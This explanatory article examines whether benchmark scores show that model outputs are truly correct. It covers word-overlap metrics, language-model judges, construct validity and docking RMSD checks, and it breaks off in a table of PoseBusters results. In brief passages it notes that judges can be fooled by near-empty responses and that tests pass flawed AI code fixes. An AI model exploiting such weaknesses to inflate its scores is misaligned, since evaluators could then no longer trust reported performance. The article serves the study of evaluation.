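# Whether a model's score on a metric shows that its predictions are correct in meaning

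## What a metric records and what makes a prediction correct

Researchers evaluate a machine-learning model by running it on test cases and scoring its outputs. The score may be the share of exam questions the model answered correctly, or the average difference between the temperatures it forecast and those measured the next day. Developers use these scores to choose between designs, and buyers and regulators treat them as evidence of what a model can do, which assumes that outputs that score well are correct. They often are, but a model can also score well with outputs that are false, physically impossible or meaningless in their field, and the score alone does not show the difference.

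### From outputs to a score

A benchmark is a standard test on which many people run their models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides it into four parts: a problem that specifies what the model has to predict, a dataset with a portion held back for testing, a metric, and a public ranking. One of the paper's examples is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, where the model receives an image and outputs a digit from 0 to 9. The **reference** is the stored answer, label, measurement or solution with which evaluators compare an output. In MNIST, it is the label stored with each test image. The **metric** is a fixed rule that turns the outputs into a number. On MNIST, an output gets one point if it matches the label, and the score is the average over all the test images. Current methods reach about 99.87%.

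In symbols, Freiesleben and Zezulka write the result as an average error:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),\, y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ an input, $f(x_i)$ the output, $y_i$ the reference, $D_e$ the test set and $\ell$ the rule that compares output with reference. The score depends only on these terms, so for MNIST it compares the output with the label somebody attached to the digit, not with the digit the writer meant to write. This hardly matters for MNIST, since the two nearly always match.

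A large, clean test set doesn't fix a mismatch between the metric and correctness. If the test cases are independent of the model and of each other, come from one population, and are numerous enough, the score is a good estimate of what the model would score on new cases from that population. But if $\ell$ gives points to wrong outputs, those points still count toward the score, and a larger test set only makes the estimate of that score more precise.

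### Who decides what is right

An output is **semantically correct** when it is right about what it refers to, judged by the standards of its domain and not by the metric. A radiologist can say whether a description of a scan is true, and a laboratory experiment can show whether a drug molecule sits in a protein the way a program predicted. Physical law rules out some outputs without any experiment, such as a molecule with two atoms in the same place. Software is usually judged by whether it serves the purpose of the person who asked for it.

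None of these is a perfect standard. Experts disagree, instruments have errors, and users often don't say everything they want. Physical law can show that an output is wrong but not that it is right, since a molecule can obey every law of chemistry and still be in the wrong position. So "right in the domain" has to mean something like "a competent judge, with the relevant evidence, would accept it". That is vaguer than a metric, which is a large part of why people use metrics.

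### Two verdicts on every output

Each output now has two verdicts, one from the metric and one from the domain. A **false pass** is an output that the metric accepts and a competent judge would reject. A **false fail** is an output that the metric rejects and a competent judge would accept. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs and the counts come out like this:

| | Right in the domain | Wrong in the domain | Total |
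|---|---|---|---|
| Metric accepts | 30 | 30 (false passes) | 60 |
| Metric rejects | 2 (false fails) | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The metric gives a score of 60%, but only 32 of the 100 outputs are right. Half of the 60 outputs that pass are wrong. Discarding the 40 that fail loses only two right outputs. The metric therefore accepts most of the right outputs (30 of 32) but also accepts many of the wrong ones (30 of 68).

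Evaluators normally publish only the score of 60%. Any number of the 60 passes could be wrong and any number of the 40 failures could be right, so the true share of correct predictions could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The true share equals the score minus the false passes plus the false fails, which here is 60 − 30 + 2 = 32%. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. With 30 false passes and 30 false fails, the score and the true share would both be 60%, but still only half of the passes would be correct.

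Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out the relation for a metric that is itself a language model, one that marks another model's answers as correct or incorrect. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers, $q_1$ the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. The expected score is then

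$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}] = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

The paper's running example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. With this judge, a model that got everything wrong would score 30%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% would score 84%. The score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. A real improvement of ten points raises the score by only six.

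An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for $\theta$. But estimating those rates requires answers that people have also marked. For a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 such answers to get an interval less than ten points wide, even with unlimited machine-marked answers. The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same on new answers as on the checked ones. If a newer model's mistakes are more plausible, the judge would presumably mark more of them correct, and the old rates would no longer apply.

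*Catching One in Five* (2026), on automated checks of AI agents that carry out transactions, describes a checker that caught only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. Even when such a checker reports no faults, that result sets no upper limit on the true fault rate unless it is combined with human data.

### When the average misleads and the verdicts don't

The **accuracy paradox** is a different problem that often gets confused with this one. If 99 of every 100 patients are healthy, a program that calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate but useless. The program makes no false passes in the sense above, since each patient it gets credit for is healthy.

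In the classic case, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the country in 1884. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, he made 2,803 forecasts, 100 of which called for a tornado, and claimed accuracies between 95.6% and 98.6%. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research body CAWCR, gives the full counts. A tornado followed 28 of the 100 warnings, and another 23 tornadoes occurred without a warning. In the remaining 2,680 cases, he correctly forecast no tornado. Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have missed all 51 tornadoes, but, as a critic pointed out, it would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

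Leaving aside any tornado that nobody reported, every verdict in that tally is correct, so the score can be fixed by summarising the same verdicts differently, without rechecking any forecasts. Finley correctly forecast 28 of 51 tornadoes, or 55%. The threat score divides the hits by all the occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or seen, which gives him 28 out of 123, or 23%, and gives the constant "no tornado" forecast zero. False passes take more work to deal with, because summarising the metric's verdicts differently won't reveal them, and somebody has to recheck the outputs.

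### Construct validity

The two-by-two table depends on a judge being able to tell whether a single output is right. People who publish benchmark scores often want to make a broader claim, such as that a model is good at reasoning, and a single answer can't establish whether that is true. Psychologists faced this problem long ago in measuring intelligence and anxiety. They use the term **construct validity** for the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure.

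*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes construct validity from simpler kinds of validity. An employer might give applicants a test with wooden blocks only to predict who will do the job well. Job performance is a criterion the employer can observe, so the test is valid for that purpose if its scores predict performance. Construct validity matters when no available criterion fully defines the quality being measured.

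They give an invented example of a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but not to justify using it to measure proneness to anxiety, because the test might be measuring academic ambition instead. To support the second use, the investigator checks whether the scores agree with other signs of anxiety, such as ratings of tenseness by people who know the students, and are unrelated to signs of ambition, such as career aims.

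Cronbach and Meehl also observed that a criterion can turn out to be worse than the test it was used to validate. The first evidence for thermometers was that their readings agreed with how hot things felt, but today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. Similarly, when a metric's score conflicts with a human's judgment, the human isn't necessarily right.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the same thinking to machine learning. In their scheme, a score supports a conclusion only together with extra assumptions, and broader conclusions need more of them. To conclude from good benchmark results that a model does a task well, one must assume that the prediction problem accurately describes the task, that the data represent the task's categories, and that the metric reflects performance on the task. A false pass is evidence against the assumption about the metric.

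*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks meant to measure different abilities agreed with each other as strongly as benchmarks for the same ability. For example, the ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A benchmark's name is therefore weak evidence of what it measures. This doesn't quite prove that the names are wrong, because if stronger models are better at nearly everything, rankings will agree whatever the tests measure.

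### How benchmark authors handle it

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence on how often people who build benchmarks check any of this. It reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445.

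The researchers checked the screening step by sorting a random 50 of the papers by hand and comparing the results with the model's. The model had accepted 10 papers, 8 of them correctly, and rejected 40, one of them wrongly. It kept 20% of the sample, close to the 18% that people kept, even though one in five of its acceptances was a mistake. The experts could remove wrongly accepted papers later, but the wrongly rejected ones were permanently lost.

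For each paper, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon that the benchmark was meant to capture, the task, the metric, and the paper's claims. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else. Language models served as judges in 17.1%, and human raters in 13.0%. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to appeared in 53.4% of the papers, and 32.4% compared the models with people.

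These figures show how common certain practices are, not how often a metric marks a wrong prediction as correct. Exact matching, for example, is almost faultless when the answer is a whole number but poor when it is a sentence. Some of the figures are also uncertain. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed only 54% of the time on whether the authors had assessed their own benchmark's validity, so "about half" is a safer reading than 53.4%.

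Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations:

- define the phenomenon
- measure only that phenomenon
- choose test items that represent the task
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for test items leaking into training data
- compare models with proper statistics
- analyse the errors
- justify the claim that the benchmark is valid

One evaluation of GSM8K found the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, but less clearly valid when people extend the result to "logical reasoning".

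The advice on errors is to study how models fail. A researcher who reads only the answers marked wrong can find correct answers among them, but will miss any wrong answers that were marked correct. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats much of the review's checklist and adds that evaluators should compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, also warns that the decision to automate pushes evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score.

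### Where the gap gets in

The rule for comparing a prediction with the expected answer is the most obvious source of scoring errors. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) describes a false fail, in which a model solves a logic puzzle but gets no credit because it gets the complicated answer format wrong. A looser rule would accept that answer but would probably also accept some wrong ones.

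Even when the scoring rule works perfectly, the stored label can be wrong. A model then gets the point if it repeats the error and loses it if its prediction is correct.

Some test items can be solved without the skill they are meant to test. For example, a model may correctly answer questions about a medical scan even when the scan has been removed. Those answers are correctly scored as right, but they don't show that the model can read scans.

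Finally, the metric may omit something the domain requires. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests.

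## Question answering: wording scores and model judges

The comparison rule is hardest to get right when the answer is free text, because one right answer can have hundreds of wordings and a wrong answer may differ from the reference by a single word. For about two decades, evaluators mostly counted the words an answer shared with the reference. Later they began to compare words by meaning, and now they increasingly use another language model to grade answers.

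### Counting shared words

Exact match is the strictest rule. The evaluator lower-cases the output and the reference, strips the punctuation, and gives a point only if the two strings are then identical. Exact match suits short answers such as "1912" or "Paris", but not full sentences.

Token F1 gives partial credit. A token is a word or a piece of one, and here each word counts as one token. Precision $P$ is the share of the output's words that occur in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that occur in the output, and F1 combines them:

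$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in output} + \text{words in reference}}$$

Suppose the reference is "the patient should not take aspirin" and a model gives the opposite advice, "the patient should take aspirin". All five of its words are in the reference, so precision is 5/5, recall is 5/6, and F1 is 10/11, or 0.91. Another model correctly answers "aspirin is unsafe for her", but shares only the word "aspirin" with the reference, so precision is 1/5, recall is 1/6, and F1 is 2/11, or 0.18. Many versions of the metric drop "the" and "a" before counting, which would change the F1 scores to 0.89 and 0.20. With a pass mark of 0.5, the first answer would be a false pass and the second a false fail.

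BLEU and ROUGE extend the count to sequences of words. Researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. Let $p_n$ be the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, $c$ the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor penalises outputs shorter than the reference. ROUGE followed in 2004 for summaries. ROUGE-2 is an F1 over two-word sequences. ROUGE-L uses the longest run of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here is how the two answers about aspirin do:

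| Metric | "the patient should take aspirin" | "aspirin is unsafe for her" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| BLEU, sequences of one and two words only | 0.71 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.91 | 0.18 |

Dropping "not" breaks two of the reference's five word pairs, so metrics that use pairs penalize the omission slightly, but they still score the dangerous answer much higher than the other. Full BLEU gives both answers zero, since neither shares a four-word sequence with the reference. Its designers meant it for counts pooled over a whole test set, where errors on single sentences partly average out. It is little use for checking one answer, or for formal mathematics, where one changed symbol can change the theorem.

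These metrics are old, but researchers still use them. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025, and found BLEU in 81.5% of those on machine translation. *References Matter* (2025) found ROUGE in 79% of recent papers on summarisation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used both metrics to compare machine-written peer reviews, a very free-form kind of text, with human ones.

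### Comparing words by meaning

BERTScore, from 2019, was designed to credit paraphrases. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its sentence, so words with similar uses get similar lists. The metric pairs each word of the output with the most similar word of the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. It then pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word of the output to get recall, and combines the two into an F1. An output containing "unsafe" can get some credit this way when the reference has "should not take" instead.

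Negation is still a problem, and the aspirin example suggests why. The opposite advice contains five of the reference's six words and lacks only "not".

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, collected 81 published medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. They gave language models the abstracts of those earlier studies and had them write each meta-analysis's conclusion. In one condition they reversed the factual claims in every abstract, and the models wrote coherent, false conclusions based on the reversed claims. Ha and colleagues scored every generated conclusion against the published one, using BERTScore and a panel of three language models that graded from 0 to 5.

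| Model | BERTScore, true abstracts | BERTScore, reversed abstracts | Panel, true abstracts | Panel, reversed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| O4 Mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |

With the reversed evidence, the panel's scores fell by more than half, while BERTScore hardly changed. BERTScore was slightly higher for five of the seven models tested, though the differences are within the margin of error. The models' conclusions were false, although a model told to synthesise the evidence arguably followed its instructions.

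BERTScore isn't always wrong when it disagrees with a model judge, though. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 models on tasks from German public administration. To score factual correctness, a judge (GPT-4o Mini) split each output and its reference into single claims and checked each list against the other. On summarisation, Mistral Large 3 ranked first for factual correctness but 16th on BERTScore, and GPT-OSS 120B ranked second and 29th.

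Dalerci and colleagues traced the gap to length. BERTScore's precision falls when an output contains many words with no counterpart in the reference. The judge reduced long outputs to about as many claims as short ones, so filler didn't lower their scores. Only six of the 39 models wrote summaries more than three times as long as the references, and the other 33 ranked much the same on both metrics. A summary three times the expected length is arguably worse, even if every claim in it is true. The six models' low BERTScore ranks therefore reflect length, but readers could easily mistake them for evidence of factual errors. For this reason, MÖVE averages the two metrics with two others. It also reports BLEU, ROUGE and exact match, but leaves them out of the overall score.

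### Eight classes of answer

"Right" and "wrong" are too coarse for most of these disputes. An answer can be right but too long, right but incomplete, or right with a falsehood attached. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, sorted answers into eight classes. For the question "Name three cities in Europe", they run from best to worst as follows:

- exact: the reference answer, word for word
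- equivalent: the same answer in other words
- alternative-correct: three other European cities
- overinclusive-valid: a right answer plus true details nobody asked for
- partial: only two cities
- overinclusive-invalid: a right answer plus a false addition, such as a city outside Europe
- invalid: a wrong answer
- contradictory: an answer that contradicts the reference or the question's premise

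The top three classes share first place, which leaves 25 pairs in which one class should rank above the other. Yotkova and colleagues asked whether a metric's average score is higher for the better class in each pair, whether the metric can separate neighbouring classes, and whether their own metric, CAP, still works on answers that language models write freely.

The first two questions required answers whose class was already known. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 8,827 answers to fit assigned classes, and people relabelled 1,638 of them, mostly agreeing with the intended classes. Among the metrics compared, METEOR counts matching words, including synonyms and words with the same stem, and COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations.

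| Metric | Better answer scored higher | Class pairs inverted, of 25 | True additions scored above false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 51.6% | 14 | 34.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 55.4% | 12 | 27.7% |
| METEOR | 53.7% | 12 | 36.4% |
| BERTScore | 56.2% | 11 | 30.9% |
| COMET | 61.1% | 9 | 41.6% |
| CAP | 77.7% | 4 | 69.5% |

Guessing would get 50% in the first and last columns. The word-overlap metrics and BERTScore barely beat guessing overall. Every metric except CAP did worse than guessing at telling a right answer with true details from a right answer with a made-up detail, which is probably the distinction that matters most to a reader.

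CAP works by checking what implies what. A small model first rewrites the question and the reference answer as one statement $g$, and the question and the model's answer as another, $p$. A second model, trained for natural language inference, then estimates the probability that one statement implies the other, contradicts it, or leaves it open. The score for one direction is

$$D(a \to b) = P_{\text{implies}} + 0.30\,P_{\text{open}}$$

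and the two directions combine as

$$\text{CAP} = 0.85\,D(g \to p) + 0.15\,D(p \to g)$$

If the inference model were always certain and right, CAP would give an equivalent answer 1 and a contradiction 0, as it should. But a partial answer would get 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.30, or about 0.90, because it follows from the reference but does not imply it. A complete answer with true details added would get 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15, or about 0.41, because it implies the reference but does not follow from it. CAP therefore scores the incomplete answer higher, and in the tests it put such pairs in the intended order only 16.3% of the time. A different but equally right answer would get 0.30, because it neither implies the reference nor follows from it.

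How much this matters depends on how often models give such answers. For the third research question, people labelled about 1,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B. CAP's class averages mostly kept the order, with four, six and two inversions respectively. But 448 of GPT-4o's 999 labelled answers were either alternative-correct or right with true additions. Those two classes averaged 0.32 and 0.40 on CAP, against 0.26 for invalid answers. A developer using CAP to pass or fail single answers would have trouble setting a good pass mark.

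The model that rewrites answers for CAP scored 96.6 out of 100 on BLEU, yet human checkers marked 7.5% of sampled rewrites as wrong, and 32.9% of those for long questions. Mostly the model had just joined the question and answer, which keeps nearly all the words. Yotkova and colleagues didn't test a model judge alongside CAP because they considered judges too costly and too hard to reproduce, so their results don't show whether a judge would have done better.

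### Grading with a language model

To use a model as a judge, the evaluator writes a prompt containing the question, the answer to be graded, usually a reference answer, and a rubric listing what earns points. The judge returns a verdict or a score. It can accept "aspirin is unsafe for her" and reject "the patient should take aspirin" because it isn't limited to comparing wording.

Yang and colleagues found that less than 1% of text-generation papers before 2023 used model judges. In 2025, 46% did, more than the 43% that used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking the judge against human judgments.

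A model judge may not always assess meaning better than a formula does. Wei, Morrell and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-KG*, tested this with knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as triples such as "Henry VIII, child, Elizabeth I". They took a small piece of a graph and removed or replaced either an entity or a relation. A language model then wrote both versions as prose. They kept a text only if a model could recover exactly the right triples from it, so each pair of texts differed in a known way.

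No method was best throughout. Many methods did worse on changed relations than on changed entities, which is worrying because "drug A treats disease X" and "drug A causes disease X" differ only in the relation. Judges matched or beat the older methods on changed relations, but the older methods beat most of the judges when an entity was missing. BERTScore beat every other method, including the judges, on texts about which species eat or pollinate which.

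This comparison is a bit unfair to the judges. Wei and colleagues tuned a cut-off for each numerical metric on separate data, whereas the judges had to decide whether two passages were semantically similar. A judge might reasonably rate two passages as similar if they are over a hundred words long and differ by one entity. Two of the judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also now well behind the best models.

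### How often judges agree with experts

Raw agreement can make a judge seem more reliable than it is. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Model judges became popular because of a figure from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports as 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people. The figure measures agreement about which chatbot reply people preferred, not which reply was correct.

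Results on correctness are mixed. *BLUEX v2* (2026) used questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Two human graders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82, and the judge agreed with them at 0.69 and 0.64. Its most common error was the false pass. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the reverse on questions about statutes:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
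| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge almost never passed a wrong answer, but it failed 15% of the right ones, typically because they were true but less specific than the reference. The model under test scored 62% when the judge graded it and 72% when people did. The human graders were two of the paper's authors, who had no specialised legal training but could see the official answers.

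Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*. They gathered 9,217 scores that physicians had given to written clinical answers in seven studies, then had language models grade answers on five tasks with the same rubrics. On three tasks, the best of three commercial models agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. It agreed less often on the other two. On questions about how to manage a patient, for instance, its agreement with physicians was 84%, compared with 95% between physicians.

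The judge that performed best varied a lot. On a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score as the physicians 68% of the time, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did so about 30% of the time. Claude was the harshest of the three on one task and the most lenient on another. An evaluator who chose a judge by its general reputation could easily have chosen a poor one.

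*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison in which the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion, since one that is good at spotting omissions may be poor at judging safety.

A model judge did well in *WER is Unaware* (2025), where it rated how far speech-recognition errors had changed the clinical meaning of conversations with patients. It matched the agreed expert label in 90% of 50 cases, and came closer to those labels than one of the two clinicians did.

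### What judges get wrong

Model judges tend to score answers too high when they look plausible. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared judges with expert markers on students' mathematics. The experts required the steps in the rubric, while the judge gave credit for an approach that looked sensible or a correct final line. In two of the cases the paper discusses, the judge identified the student's key mistake but still scored the solution too high, so the problem there was less in finding the error than in deciding how many marks to deduct for it.

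Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took records of AI agents that had correctly completed tasks in a simulated medical records system and inserted one of eight kinds of clinical error, producing 416 faulty records. Six judges then looked for the errors. When the judges saw only the final answer, they could not detect errors that left it unchanged, and they also flagged 56% of the correct records. They did much better with access to the clinical evidence. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered the detection rate for misreported clinical values by 0.18. MedGemma, the judge built for medicine, did worse than the general-purpose model and was the only judge to miss medication overdoses.

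A judge's accuracy also depends on how it uses a reference answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference tend to credit wrong answers, while judges that rely on one alone mark down right answers that it omits. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) found that, on riddles from many cultures, individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, but only about 5% of the answers people had labelled simply correct. CAP also scores valid answers too low when they differ from the expected one.

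Model judges can also give credit for text that adds no information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) paired 50 responses with longer versions that elaborated without adding facts. Three of the judges it tested clearly preferred the longer version, while Claude slightly preferred the original. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for length in any of 21 judges, but it used one set of conversation questions and one rubric, and it cautions against generalising. Padding therefore seems to be a problem with particular judges and prompts. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that judges can also mark responses with practically no content as correct.

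Taking a vote among several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles*, the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 errors that a cheaper grading model had made with high confidence and gave the same items to three language models. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would have been expected. The rubric's wording may have pointed clearly to one answer while the human label gave another, in which case some of the errors could be in the human labels.

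Getting the same scores from repeated runs of one judge is also weak evidence that the scores are correct. Dalerci and colleagues ran GPT-4o Mini ten times on the same outputs and got nearly the same scores each time. When they compared it with judges from two other companies, the spread in scores was two to four times larger. GPT-4o Mini had also marked some answers that exactly matched the reference as unfaithful to the source, because the source didn't state the causal link explicitly. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a similar case in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human scores.

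### The case for judges

None of this is evidence in favor of the word-counting metrics. In MedMeta, the judges detected a reversal of the evidence that BERTScore almost entirely missed. Judges are also far cheaper and faster than experts, and experts disagree with each other too. Dalerci and colleagues point out that human agreement on whether a summary is faithful overlaps with the agreement they measured between judges, so part of the disagreement comes from the task.

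Model judges' scores are also more reliable as averages than for single answers. Ha and colleagues compared their panel with nine annotators from pharmacy, biology and biohealth. The two sets of scores had correlations between 0.65 and 0.81, and the panel's scores were not significantly higher or lower on average. But for any one conclusion, the two scores could easily differ by 1.5 points on the five-point scale. A difference that large is tolerable for comparing two models over 81 conclusions, but not for deciding whether a particular conclusion is safe to act on. They ran this check only on ordinary conclusions, not on those from reversed evidence.

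If the errors are stable, an evaluator can correct for them. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* accepted 85% of right answers and rejected 97% of wrong ones. If it gave another model a score of 50%, the formula from the previous section would estimate that model's true accuracy at about 57%. Lee and colleagues found that, if the judge is accurate enough, the corrected estimate can be less noisy than one from human grading alone, because the judge can mark many more answers.

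That condition may not hold, because error rates can shift from one model to the next. In *CulturalRiddles*, the judges were most lenient towards the strongest models, and jointly accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections also become unstable when the human-graded sample is small.

Buckley and colleagues tried to improve the judge itself by training a fairly small open model, Qwen3-32B, on answers that physicians had already scored, using between two and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose from 82% to 92% on difficult published cases, which matched the physicians' agreement with each other, and from 46% to 61% on the set with the 19-point rubric. Putting scored examples in the prompt was much less reliable, and on one task it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%. They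 also used the trained judge to reproduce the main findings of five published studies without any new human grading.

A judge trained this way learns the physicians' standards, including the lax ones. Buckley and colleagues used their judge to grade GPT-5 on cases cut off after 50 tokens, or about 40 words of a text that normally exceeds 1,000. GPT-5 solved 42% of the cases under a common rule that gives credit if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in a list of ten, but only 12% when just its first choice counted. The researchers suspect that the rubrics may reward good guesses rather than clinical reasoning.

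## Molecular docking: accurate positions that break the rules of chemistry

The usual metric for molecular docking gave full scores to predicted molecules that could not exist, even though docking looks easier to grade than free text. It looks easier because the metric is the distance between predicted atom positions and those measured in a laboratory.

### Poses and the 2 Å rule

Many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket of a protein and change what the protein does. Chemists call the small molecule the ligand, the pocket the binding site, and the ligand's position and shape in the pocket its pose. Docking means predicting the pose from the structures of the protein and the ligand. Drug designers use docking to pick candidates from large libraries of molecules, and medicinal chemists study the predicted poses to judge whether a molecule could be a suitable drug. Measuring a pose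 takes much longer than predicting it, because crystallographers usually have to grow a crystal of the protein with the ligand inside.

The measured pose serves as the reference, and the standard metric is the **root-mean-square deviation** (RMSD). If the ligand has $n$ atoms, leaving out hydrogen, and $d_i$ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom $i$, then

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}$$

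Distances between poses are given in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two carbon atoms joined by a single bond are about 1.5 Å apart. By convention, a pose within 2 Å of the measured one counts as correct, and a method's success rate is the share of its poses that are correct by this standard. Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, call this threshold arbitrary but commonly used.

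Suppose a ligand has 25 atoms, of which 24 are 1 Å off and one is 5 Å off. The RMSD is √((24 × 1² + 5²)/25) = √(49/25) = 1.4 Å, so the prediction passes comfortably. But the stray atom should be about 1.5 Å from a neighbour that is only 1 Å out of place, so the predicted bond between them must be at least 5 − 1.5 − 1 = 2.5 Å long, far longer than any carbon–carbon bond. The stray atom could also overlap a protein atom without changing the RMSD, because the formula has no term for the protein.

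Acceptable poses can also fail the rule. If 20 of the 25 atoms are exactly right and the other five, in a flexible tail, are each 5 Å off, the RMSD is 2.2 Å. A chemist might well accept that pose if the tail only hangs in the surrounding water.

### PoseBusters

By early 2023, developers had published several deep-learning docking methods and reported that they beat the older programs. Those comparisons rested entirely on RMSD. Buttenschoen and colleagues then wrote PoseBusters, a program that checks whether a pose is chemically and physically possible. *TEMPL*, a later paper on pose prediction, describes their work as one of the first serious challenges to the new methods' reported performance. The main checks are these:

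| Check | A pose passes if |
|---|---|
| Chirality | the ligand has the same handedness as the real molecule |
| Bond lengths and angles | they are within 25% of the expected limits |
| Ring flatness | the atoms of each aromatic ring lie within 0.25 Å of one plane |
| Energy | the ligand's energy is at most 100 times the average for 50 relaxed shapes of the same molecule |
| Distance to the protein | no two atoms are closer than 75% of the sum of their radii |
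| Overlap with the protein | less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume lies inside the protein |

Some molecules are chiral, meaning they come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, with the same atoms and bonds. A pose with the wrong handedness is a pose of a different molecule, and proteins often bind only one of the two forms.

Buttenschoen and colleagues set the tolerances so that nearly all measured ligands would pass, which makes the checks lenient. For example, a carbon–carbon bond could stretch from 1.5 to about 1.8 Å without failing. Only poses with something badly wrong fail, so passing is fairly weak evidence that a pose is right.

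They ran five deep-learning methods against Gold and AutoDock Vina, two established programs that search for poses using explicit physical and chemical rules. The first test was the Astex Diverse set, 85 complexes (proteins with a ligand bound) that researchers had long used for this purpose:

| Method | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and physically valid |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDock (deep learning) | 72% | 47% |
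| Gold | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind (deep learning) | 59% | 5.9% |
| AutoDock Vina | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol (deep learning) | 45% | 12% |

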